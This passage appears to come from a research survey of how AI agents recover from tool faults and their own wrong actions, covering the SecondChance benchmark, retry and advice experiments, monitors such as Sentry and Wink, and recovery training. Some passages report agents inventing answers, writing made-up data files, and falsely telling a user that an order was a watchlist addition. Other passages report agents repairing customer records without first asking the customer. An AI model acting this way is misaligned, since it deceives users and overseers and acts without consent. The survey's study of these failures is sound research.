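| Llama 3.3 70B | 129 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| All twelve | 1,437 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 11 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

GPT-6.1 Sol accounts for 12 of the 22 complete recoveries without help. The other eleven models recovered completely in 10 of 1,362 cases (0.7%) without help and in 3.8% with a plan. Size made little difference among the open-weight models. When given a plan, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-35B recovered more often than models several times larger.

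Telling most models that there was an error, or where it was, changed almost nothing. On τ²-bench, eleven of the twelve models corrected no errors until they were given a plan. The exception was GPT-6.1 Sol, whose rate of complete recovery rose with each level of help, from 21% to 24%, 29% and 34%. On the Berkeley tasks, even GPT-6.1 Sol gained nothing from either kind of information.

### Asking the customer first

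Dokme and colleagues repeated the test three times on each of the 18 τ²-bench errors with a known fix, giving 54 runs at each level of help. They also scored these runs by a stricter rule that requires the agent to disclose the error and get the customer's explicit agreement before repairing it. The table shows how many of GPT-6.1 Sol's runs met each standard.

| | No help | Notice | Location | Plan |
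|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error corrected | 27 | 33 | 38 | 49 |
| Complete recovery | 20 | 27 | 32 | 44 |
| Complete recovery with prior agreement | 9 | 7 | 2 | 43 |

Knowing the error's location made the model more likely to repair it but less likely to ask the customer first. The plan included an instruction to ask, and the model nearly always followed it. For an unwanted roaming setting, telling the customer afterwards is probably enough. For a repair that costs money or can't be reversed, the stricter rule, which requires asking first, seems the better measure, and the model did worse by that rule when it knew the location.

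Without a plan, GPT-6.1 Sol told the customer about the error in 74% of its runs on these 18 errors, and no other model in the main study did so in more than 6%. With a plan, several models admitted errors that they didn't fix. For example, gpt-oss-20b acknowledged the error in 61% of its runs but never corrected it.

### Fixing the error and finishing the task

Forty AppWorld runs, spread across every level of help, passed the task's test with the original error still in place. From the published counts, they were 9 of the 16 passing runs without help, 10 of the 21 with a notice, 7 of the 15 with a location and 14 of the 32 with a plan. The tests evidently didn't cover the records that the errors had changed.

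GPT-5.5, which took part only in the repeated runs, shows the same pattern on τ²-bench. Without help, it passed the task's test in 36 of 54 runs and corrected the error in none. With a plan, it passed in 40 and corrected the error in 29. A study that scored only task success would have found the plan's small effect on passing but missed its much larger effect on correcting the error.

Agents sometimes corrected an error but did not finish the task. In the Berkeley tasks, agents with a plan corrected 72 errors but left the task unfinished in 35 of those runs. All ten of Llama 3.3 70B's repairs in τ²-bench fell short of complete recovery because the customer's goal was still unmet. In 13 of the 84 Berkeley runs where an agent with a plan had corrected the error at some point, the agent later brought it back.

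### Whether a fix exists

Before testing any model, Dokme and colleagues tried to settle whether each error had a fix, because failing to repair an unfixable error is weak evidence about an agent. For 57 errors, they carried out a sequence of permitted actions on the restored state and confirmed that it removed the error. For 15, they proved that no fix existed. The remaining 57 are unknown because they found neither a fix nor a proof that none existed.

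One of the proofs concerns a trading task in which the user asked the agent to add Zeta Corp's stock to a watchlist, but the agent had no watchlist function at that point. It placed an order to buy one share instead and told the user that the stock was on the watchlist. The trading system can cancel an order but can't delete it, and its order counter only goes up, so no action can restore the earlier records. Requiring the agent to restore them is a strict standard, since a real user would probably accept a cancelled order and an apology.

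A perfect agent could have corrected between 57 (44%) and 114 (88%) of the 129 errors. GPT-6.1 Sol faced 75 errors, of which 37 had a known fix, 15 had none and 23 were unknown. With a plan, it recovered from 20 errors, all with a known fix, which is 27% of the 75 and 54% of the 37. Six of the twelve models recovered from fewer than 10% of those 37 errors, so most of the failures on them were missed opportunities. The best open-weight model recovered from 30% of the 20 AppWorld errors with a known fix.

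In 720 attempts on τ²-bench and the Berkeley tasks, agents corrected none of the 15 errors that had no fix. This supports the proofs that no fix exists, since a single success would have refuted one. Agents corrected only four of the 57 errors whose fixability is unknown, so many of those may have no fix either. The 54% may be too high for fixable errors in general, because the errors with a known fix tend to be simple ones that affect a single field or record.

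An error with a known fix can still be hard to repair. Every model failed to correct the same 12 of the 57 errors at every level of help. Success also varied widely by kind of error. With a plan, agents in the Berkeley tasks reversed an unwanted change elsewhere in the system in 57 of 156 runs, but replaced a wrong value in only 2 of 24. In AppWorld, they restored a deleted record in 2 of 60 runs.

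### The repair window

An error that can be fixed at first may become impossible to fix later, for example when an order ships. Dokme and colleagues went through 30 of the Berkeley runs that produced the errors and checked at each state whether a fix still existed. To identify the exact action that ended the repair window, they required a working fix just before the action and a proof that none existed just after it.

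In nine runs, including the Zeta Corp order, the window for fixing the error closed at the erroneous action itself. In 14 others, the error stayed fixable until the end. In the remaining seven, the researchers could not determine whether or when the window closed.

For the nine errors, only a check before the action could have helped, because any notice afterward would have come too late. For the 14, the agent had the rest of the run to act, so even a slow monitor would have been useful. None of the 23 runs with a clear result had a window for acting that closed partway through, but this may not hold elsewhere, because the Berkeley programs change only when the agent acts, whereas a real shop ships orders and a real bank settles payments on its own schedule.

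### Why tool outages are easier

Agents recovered far less often in SecondChance than in tests of tool outages. In ToolMaze, agents recovered from 81% of explicit errors that a retry would clear, and in Sah and colleagues' tests, two models recovered from 78% of faults that occurred before anything had changed. Part of the difference arises because Zhu and colleagues define recovery much more loosely and because SecondChance includes errors that nobody can fix.

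The agents in SecondChance also often fail these tasks even without any error. In a control, ten open-weight models attempted the tasks behind 18 of the Berkeley errors under five conditions, with 180 runs per condition.

| Condition | Error corrected | Task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Clean start, no error | – | 64 |
| Error, no help | 4 | 3 |
| Error, repair plan | 48 | 27 |
| Error, plan with the exact corrective calls | 74 | 33 |
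| Error already fixed by the harness | 163 | 83 |

The models finished only 36% of the tasks from a clean start, which limits what recovery could achieve. But that limit doesn't explain why they finished 3 tasks instead of 64 when they inherited an unfixed error without help.

The main difference is probably that an outage leaves nothing to undo. A retry is then the correct response, and the harness can often retry without any judgement by the model. Repairing a wrong action takes several decisions that no retry rule can make, such as which line the customer meant and what else the mistake affected. For example, under lost confirmations, where the change had already gone through, Llama 3.1 8B still recovered in 44.5% of the runs that Sah and colleagues compared between models, helped by automatic retries and by services that blocked duplicates. In SecondChance, it completed no recoveries,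 either without help or with a plan.

Agents that received the exact corrective calls, with their arguments, still left the error in place in 106 of 180 runs, so missing information doesn't seem to be the whole problem. The Berkeley tasks continue with further scripted requests, and the models may have moved on to the next one instead of making the repair.

This differs from an earlier result for written reasoning. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) tested the language model PaLM 2 on five kinds of puzzle. When told the location of the first mistake in its own solutions, PaLM 2 corrected between 18% and 44% of its wrong answers, compared with 5% to 22% when given a random location. GPT-4, the best model tested at finding mistakes, located them correctly only about half the time. The researchers concluded that models struggle mainly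 to find errors, and can correct them once told where the errors are.

In that experiment, however, the researchers deleted the wrong step and had the model write a new one, so the model never had to undo anything. An agent can't reverse a roaming change in the phone company's records by rewriting its own text. It has to work out what the tool call did and which new call reverses it, and only the plan supplied that information.

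*RePoT* (2026), which tested models that solve problems by writing programs, similarly found that telling a model about an error helped much less than giving it usable information. On its recovery benchmark, models recovered in at most 3.1% of cases when the feedback contained only the error. In every condition that included information from a saved checkpoint, the recovery rate was at least 30% for a mid-sized GPT model and at least 70% for Gemini. In the desktop tests by Bang and colleagues, agents that learned of an error also improved, but they had a screenshot of the correct state to aim for.

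### Taking over another model's history

Most agents in SecondChance continued a run that a different model had started. The two GPT models always did, because only the open-weight models produced the original errors. Continuing another model's run may lower recovery rates for reasons that have little to do with the error.

Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *New Model, Old Habits*, switched models partway through long sequences of shopping, travel and search tasks. Models tended to take on the habits in the history they received. In shopping, Qwen3.5-27B normally mentions the budget and checks its work more often than the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B, but after inheriting the smaller model's history, it did both about as rarely. Strong models generally did worse after taking over from weak ones, even when the researchers compared only runs whose earlier tasks had all turned out the same way.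 Summarising the weak model's history reduced the loss but didn't remove it.

Coding agents show a similar effect. In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026) had a cheap, weaker model start repairs on SWE-bench Verified and a stronger one finish them. With the full history, the stronger model made up 47% of the difference in quality between the two for a pair of Claude models and 36% for a pair of GPT models. With the edited files but not the history, it made up 64% and 84%. When the stronger model started and the weaker one finished, removing the history made the results worse.

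The agents in SecondChance can't discard the history, because it records what the customer asked for and what the agent did. The history also presents the error as their own work. In AppWorld, the location note refers to the code "you ran" at a given step, even if another model wrote it. Attributing the error to the agent may make it harder to correct, as it did for the ordinary models in Tsui's tests.

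Models make mistakes when taking over a run even when nobody has planted an error. In *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (Li, Maeda and colleagues, 2026), six models continued another model's work with its complete history. They met every requirement in 42% to 58% of 739 constructed tasks, which involved reporting earlier decisions correctly and not repeating finished operations.

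The control on the Berkeley tasks suggests that inheriting a run is not the main cause of the low rates, at least for the open-weight models. When the harness had already fixed the error, those models finished 83 of 180 tasks from the inherited state, compared with 64 from a clean start. They had less work left to do from the inherited state, which would hide some of the disadvantage of taking over. The control did not include GPT-6.1 Sol, which always took over from another model and was usually the stronger of the two. Its rates of 16% and 27% may therefore understate how well it would repair its own run.

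## Prompts, checkers, retry rules and training

Most models in SecondChance repaired their errors only when they received a full repair plan, which developers seldom have. Developers can give more general help by adding advice to a prompt, changing how error messages reach the agent, having the harness retry failed calls, running a second program that watches the agent, or training the model on failures. Researchers have measured the gain from each, though on different faults and mostly with small or older models.

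### Reflection and outside evidence

Much of this work builds on three methods from 2023 and 2024. In Reflexion, an agent writes down what went wrong in a failed attempt and reads its notes before trying again. In Self-Refine, a model criticises its own answer and rewrites it. CRITIC bases the criticism on outside evidence, such as the results of a web search or of running code.

Later tests mostly favoured correction based on outside evidence. Jie Huang and colleagues (2024) found in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that self-correction without it often makes answers worse. In *ReliabilityBench*, agents that reflected on their failures recovered from a smaller share of faults than agents that did not. Reflection has done better when an agent carries lessons from one task to the next, though after a silent fault the agent has no error to reflect on. Ji, Lu and colleagues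 (2026) found in *Sentry* that Reflexion raised the average reward of Qwen3.5-9B on WebShop, a simulated online shop, from 0.186 to 0.295 out of 1.

### Advice, an extra turn or a retry

*AgentFaultBench* tests whether advice helps an agent more than a plain second chance. Its agents handle an incident in a private copy of GitLab. They read some files, check the existing issues, open one new issue, write a report and verify the result. The prompt supplies the text of the issue and the report, so the tasks measure whether agents carry out the steps, not how well they write. The faults include rate limits lasting one or five seconds, a burst of server errors, a forged message saying that verification has passed, and the loss of a permission needed to finish.

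If an agent tries to finish with steps still missing, the harness can give it one more turn. The message for that turn is either a neutral reminder, which only invites the agent to continue, or advice that lists the unfinished steps and ends with "If any required step remains blocked, report incomplete." A run succeeds if the issue and report are correct and the agent followed the required procedure.

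The main comparison has 216 matched pairs of runs per model. Advice changed success by −8.33 points for GPT-4o mini, 0.00 for GPT-4.1 mini and +1.06 for GPT-4.1. Some runs never finished, so the figure for GPT-4.1 could be between −4.63 and +11.11, depending on how they would have ended. GPT-4.1's scores are also weak evidence about the effects of faults because, with the neutral reminder, it skipped required steps in 15 of its 32 completed clean runs, although all 32 ended with the right issue and report.

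GPT-4o mini's loss is easier to explain. In all 20 pairs where the agent succeeded with the neutral reminder and failed with the advice, the fault was a short rate limit. The advised agent still had its tools but called none of them and reported the task as incomplete, when waiting a few seconds would have been enough. The advice's last sentence probably encouraged the agent to stop, though other parts of the message could have done so too. In a separate study, GPT-6.1 Sol also did worse with advice, by 7.91 points, and all of its losses came during bursts of server errors.

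An earlier experiment also tested an automatic retry. The table shows GPT-4o mini's successes.

| Fault | Runs per column | No extra help | One automatic retry | Extra turn, neutral reminder | Extra turn, advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 22 | 23 | 24 | 22 |
| Rate limit | 48 | 21 | 46 | 46 | 43 |
| Forged verification | 24 | 1 | 3 | 23 | 24 |
| Burst of server errors | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
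| Lost permission | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A retry rule helped as much as an extra turn against rate limits, and it needs no judgement from the model. The rule did almost nothing against forged verification, because no error triggered it. The extra turn worked there partly because the harness detected that no verification had run. An agent that gets another turn after trying to finish can infer that something is missing.

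A revised policy gives the agent information from the harness's records, such as whether a request was ever sent, and suggests the next step. On six new tasks, GPT-4o mini reached the correct final state in 161 of 192 runs with this policy, compared with 142 with a neutral reminder. On three earlier tasks, the policy raised the number of correct runs from 72 to 82 of 96. All of that gain came from requests that were never sent and changes whose confirmation was lost.

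GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 gained nothing measurable from advice. Of the 96 runs per policy on the earlier tasks, only 84 could succeed. Claude completed all 84 with automatic recovery alone, and GPT-6.1 Sol completed at least 83. These tasks therefore can't show whether advice would help strong models with harder faults.

### How the error reaches the agent

Woo and colleagues kept the error the same and changed how the agent receives it. They sorted errors into temporary ones, ones that the agent can fix by changing the call, and ones that it can't fix. For each kind they wrote one sentence of guidance, such as that repeating the same call should work. They then compared several forms of delivery, including these:

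- **Unchanged:** the error arrives as the tool's result, without guidance.
- **Guidance in the result:** the sentence follows the error in the tool's result.
- **Replacement:** the software deletes the failed call and describes the error in a note added to the user's earlier message, with the guidance.
- **New message:** the failed call stays, and the same note arrives in a new user message after it.

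Five of six open models retried a temporarily failed call in at most 37% of cases when the error was unchanged, but they acted correctly almost every time when it came in a note.

Replacing the failed call with a note made Llama models keep calling tools when they should have stopped. After an error that no call could fix, Llama 3.3 70B correctly stopped in 95% of cases when the error was left unchanged, 2% when the note replaced the failed call, and 100% when the note came in a new message after it. Stronger wording didn't help the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, which kept calling tools in all 60 test cases even when the replacement note ordered it not to. When the note came in a new message, it stopped in 59 of 60. On constructed tasks, the other models did about equally well with either method.

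The new message also helped when Woo and colleagues inserted errors at 30 points in real coding sessions, raising the share of correct next actions from 21% to 56% for one Qwen3.6 model and from 23% to 58% for another. These gains reflect both the placement and the guidance, which names the right action, so they partly measure how well models follow instructions.

In practice, software has to identify the kind of error before it can give the model matching guidance. Woo and colleagues built this into the program that runs the model and tested it on ToolMaze's explicit faults. Success rose by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion. Most of the gain came from transient faults, where Qwen3-8B's success rate rose from 3% to 43%. The software gave the right guidance for only 29.8% of the errors, the wrong guidance for 3.9% and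 none for the rest. A version that was given the exact kind of each injected fault scored a further 17 to 19 points higher.

The same software made no measurable difference on Kraishan's 24 tasks. One reason may be that a missing tool was the only fault that clearly lowered recovery there, and the software treats that fault as ambiguous and offers no guidance.

With a coding agent, the clearest benefit of the new message was more honest reporting. When a data service refused access, the agent reported the problem in all 12 runs with the message. Without it, the agent wrote a results file in 5 of 12 runs, and those files had to contain made-up data. The guidance to retry is safe only for calls that change nothing or are protected by a safeguard such as an idempotency key.

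Tian and colleagues tested more direct information. After an agent failed a task, they briefly told it what was wrong with the tools, and most of the failures became successes. They conclude that agents fail mainly because they misdiagnose the problem. However, the faults they injected always leave a workaround, unlike some of the errors in SecondChance.

### A monitor that checks answers against tool results

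*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* adds a monitor that tries to catch invented answers. The researchers first had a language model judge whether each final answer was made up. Of the model's 118 objections, 39 were to correct answers and 46 to wrong ones. Because a model is close to guessing when it judges an answer it cannot verify, the researchers moved most of the checking into ordinary code.

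The final version works as follows:

1. Once a visible error has occurred, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reads the run after every step and can send the agent an instruction, up to five times per run.
2. When the agent submits an answer, the code picks out the main values in it. If the task asks for a total, an average or a count, the code recalculates it from the data the agent retrieved and objects if the results differ.
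3. For other answers, the code objects if none of the main values appears in any tool result.
4. If the answer contains no value to check, the monitor asks the agent to restate its result and checks again.
5. A language model then checks only whether the answer addresses a different question from the one the user asked.

After an objection, the agent can revise its answer once, so a false alarm doesn't have to cost a correct answer.

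Four agents, from Llama 3.1 8B to DeepSeek-V4, attempted 30 tasks under nine kinds of fault, in 2,100 runs with a monitor and 2,100 without. With the monitor, correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3% and invented answers fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. The two Llama models gained the most, about 20 points each. Claude Haiku 4.5's rate of invented answers fell by 6.9 points, but its rate of correct answers also fell, by 5.7 points. The monitor averaged 6.4 model calls per run, and the agents took about 11 steps.

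The monitor helped least with truncated data, the fault that led to the most invented answers, reducing them only from 38.3% to 32.1%. In one case, an agent added up the half of the rows it had received and reported revenue of $32,000 when the true figure was $48,750. Recalculating from those rows gives the same wrong total. The monitor also starts only after a visible error, so it did not act in 224 of the 324 runs with this fault.

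One line in the prompt, an instruction to report missing data and never make up a value, accounted for more than half of the reduction in invented answers. Invented answers fell from 17.3% to 13.7%, while correct answers stayed almost level at 44.9%. The line helped when a tool returned an explicit error, but not when the data was truncated. Kraishan describes an earlier study in which a short warning in the prompt helped models notice wrong results from a faulty calculator. So a warning can help when the agent is able to spot the fault, but a truncated table may look complete.

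Letting agents change the access settings of a blocked file raised DeepSeek-V4's rate of correct answers on those tasks from 9.7% to 81.9%, a far larger gain than it got from any monitor. Llama 3.1 8B reached only 4.2%. On a real system, a file may be blocked for a reason, so developers can't always give agents this permission.

### Sentry and Wink

Sentry and Wink watch for an agent's own mistakes rather than injected faults. At every step, Sentry, designed by Ji and colleagues, examines the agent's action and its five most recent rounds of reasoning, action and result. If the action is invalid, Sentry prompts the agent for a valid one. If the agent is stuck or its reasoning doesn't match its observations, Sentry retrieves up to five lessons from similar failures to guide the next step. Ten rounds later, it assesses whether the agent has recovered, without access to the task's score, and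 stores a new lesson only if the agent has recovered.

To measure the effect of this guidance, Ji and colleagues continued runs from 200 points where Sentry had intervened, both with and without the guidance. Agents recovered from the immediate problem in 60.5% of the continuations with guidance and 33.5% of those without. The final score was higher with guidance in 74 pairs, the same in 101 and lower in 25.

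Unneeded interventions can make an agent perform worse. When Sentry intervened without first checking whether the agent needed help, the agent's average reward on WebShop was 0.136, compared with 0.170 without help. Human reviewers judged 85.8% of 113 interventions by the full system useful. Sentry used 54% more tokens than the agent alone. It made short web tasks slower but saved 32 to 46 seconds per task in coding and simulated phone apps, where stuck agents waste the most time.

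The timing of the lessons also mattered, since recovery rules can mislead an agent when nothing has gone wrong. On new WebShop tasks, an agent that saw stored lessons only after a failure earned 0.364, compared with 0.296 when it also had the full list in view throughout.

*Wink* works on a much larger scale, with the coding agents that Meta's engineers use. At fixed intervals, a language model checks the run so far for loops, repeated tool errors and departures from the user's instructions. If it finds one, it adds a correction to the agent's conversation. The agent doesn't wait for this check, so a correction sometimes arrives after the agent has recovered.

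Wink's developers report that agents recovered in 90.9% of the 5,194 runs that needed one correction and in 79.1% of those that needed several. Another language model judged whether the problem had stopped and the agent was making progress within the next 15 steps. The developers checked some of its positive verdicts by hand and found 86% of them right. They did not compare these rates with those of untreated runs. A third of agents recovered unaided in Ji and colleagues' tests, so Wink can't be credited with the full 90.9%.

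A 15-day live experiment in which half of the traffic had Wink gives a better estimate. With Wink, 5.07% of tool calls failed, compared with 5.29% without it. Tokens per session were 5.3% lower and engineers' interventions 4.2% lower. In another comparison, the share of checks that found a problem fell from 18.61% to 15.14%. These effects are small but reliable. Wink also raises false alarms, since the developers required only that at least 80% of alarms be correct.

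Ji and colleagues compared both systems on the same tasks with Qwen3.5-9B.

| Test | Measure | No help | Wink | Sentry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | Average reward, from 0 to 1 | 0.170 | 0.264 | 0.468 |
| AppWorld | Checks passed per task (%) | 25.6 | 27.6 | 38.5 |
| SWE-bench Lite | Bugs fixed (%) | 20 | 18 | 30 |
| Mind2Web Replay | Steps completed (%) | 42.0 | 37.0 | 73.6 |

Wink did worse than no help on two of the four tests. It was built for Meta's own tools and stronger models, so a small model on other tasks is a hard test for it. Part of Sentry's lead may also come from its own developers having tested it.

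### Training on injected tool failures

Training can teach a model to recover from faults, so that it needs less help during the run. To train *PALADIN*, Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025) started with recorded runs from ToolBench, a large collection of tool-use tasks. They cut each run off at its first failure, such as a timeout or a malformed reply, and had GPT-5 write a continuation that recovers. They then trained four open models on more than 50,000 runs, about 80% of which included a recovery. When a fault occurs in use, the system also finds the most similar of about 55 stored failures and supplies the matching recovery action.

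The table gives recovery rates in percent on the researchers' own test.

| Model | Untrained | Trained only on successful runs | PALADIN training, no stored examples | Full PALADIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 23.75 | 32.76 | 61.4 | 89.68 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 37.68 | 33.48 | 73.3 | 94.67 |
| AM-Thinking V1 | 49.87 | 51.37 | 81.2 | 96.08 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.83 | 49.2 | 48.6 | 79.77 |

The paper's main result is a rise from 23.75% to 89.86%, although its results table gives 89.68% for the same model. For Gemma, training on failures accounts for a little over half of the rise, and the stored examples account for the rest. For Llama, training on failures worked no better than training on successful runs, so almost all of the advantage comes from the stored examples.

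The test also uses the same simulator and the same seven classes of error as the training. GPT-5 wrote the recoveries in the training data and also grades the test, following guidelines on which recovery strategies are valid. A model that has learned GPT-5's way of recovering therefore has an advantage that it might not have with real tools.

The researchers report that the models keep 95.2% of their recovery performance on tools they have never seen. However, for all four models, the reported recovery rates for unseen errors are identical, after rounding, to those in the main test, which makes the evidence for generalisation hard to interpret.

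The comparison with CRITIC is also indirect because Vuddanti and colleagues gave their version a list of prepared recovery actions to choose from, which the original method does not have. With Gemma, this version recovered in 76.34% of cases, so choosing from a good list gives most of the gain even without special training.

In *Bench2Robust*, Chen and colleagues compared training a model with giving it written notes. The training used reinforcement learning, which rewards attempts that finish the task. The notes list which tool can replace which, when to retry or hand the problem over, and how often agents have recovered from each kind of error. The table shows the percentage of 402 new customer-service tasks that each of two small Qwen3 models completed when about 40% of tool calls were liable to fail or return bad data.

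| Model | No help | Training | Notes | Training and notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 20.1 | 26.4 | 36.9 | 40.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.3 | 37.4 | 39.3 | 41.4 |

The notes helped more than the training, and the weaker model gained more from both. With training and notes, Qwen3-4B did almost as well as before on tasks without injected faults (63.9% compared with 64.3%). The notes had an advantage because Chen and colleagues updated them after each test task according to whether the agent had succeeded, which a deployed system often can't find out. Training alone carried over weakly to other areas, adding 2.7 points on airline tasks and 1.5 on the Berkeley tasks.

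### Learning from the model's own errors

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO*, trained models on errors that they make themselves, such as a call with a missing parameter. Their method has three stages:

1. The model makes several attempts at the same request, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. This is GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. If every attempt scores equally badly, it has nothing to reinforce.
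2. A second model, trained on error logs, writes a realistic error message for each failed attempt without giving away the answer.
3. The model makes several new attempts from just after the failed call and the message, and training reinforces the better ones.

On the Berkeley multi-turn tasks, this raised Qwen3-8B's recovery rate by an average of 5.7 points compared with ordinary GRPO. Recovery here means finishing the task after at least one error in the model's calls. Overall accuracy rose from 42.75% to 46.75%. Extra computation doesn't explain the improvement, because ordinary GRPO reached only 41.75% with the same number of training steps. Replacing the specific error message with a generic one gave 44.00%, so the content of the feedback mattered. The best competing training method reached 44.88%, less than two points below the 46.75% reached here.

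Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, tested whether models could learn the same habit from planted errors. They trained three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on written solutions to four-digit multiplications and small Sudoku puzzles. A fifth of the solutions contained planted errors, each followed by the sentence "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step. For comparison, they trained a second copy of each model on correct solutions only.

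The models learned to notice planted errors but usually missed natural ones, which Wu and colleagues took from the copies trained on correct solutions. In Sudoku, Qwen2.5 noticed 94% of planted errors and 8% of natural ones. In multiplication, it noticed 78% of the natural errors but corrected only 40%. When it failed to correct an error, it repeated the error a quarter of the time. Accuracy in multiplication rose by less than five points for all three models. In Sudoku, it rose by about ten points for two of them and not at all for the third.

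Unfamiliar kinds of error can't explain this. When the researchers ran the error-planting program 10,000 times for each natural error, it reproduced at least 95% of those errors exactly. They think natural errors depend on the context in which the model makes them, whereas planted errors appear at random. If the model assigns a high probability to a wrong step in that context, it may also accept the step when rechecking it.

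This result is compatible with the gains from PALADIN. A timeout looks much the same in training and in use, and its error message signals when to apply what the model has learned, whereas a slip in the model's own arithmetic comes with no such signal. Fission-GRPO avoids both the mismatch between training and use and the missing signal by starting from the model's own errors and adding a message, and its tests also return messages when a call fails. None of these training studies used a leading model, and results from tiny models on multiplication are a poor guide to what large models can learn.

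### Which help works for which faults

The evidence for gains is strongest for weak and mid-sized models facing temporary errors that produce a message. A retry rule can handle many of these errors without involving the model. When the model has to decide what to do, clear guidance in a separate message and a warning prompt like ToolMaze's both work. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol already recover from nearly all simple cases, so they have little left to gain.

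Detecting a silent fault requires a check against something other than the faulty result. An extra turn caught forged verification because the harness had its own record, and the monitor's code caught values that no tool had returned. Neither method can recover rows that were never returned.

Wrong actions are the hardest faults to help agents recover from, since even a full repair plan rarely led to complete recovery in SecondChance. Help that suits one fault can hinder recovery from another. For example, advice harmed GPT-6.1 Sol's recovery during bursts of server errors.
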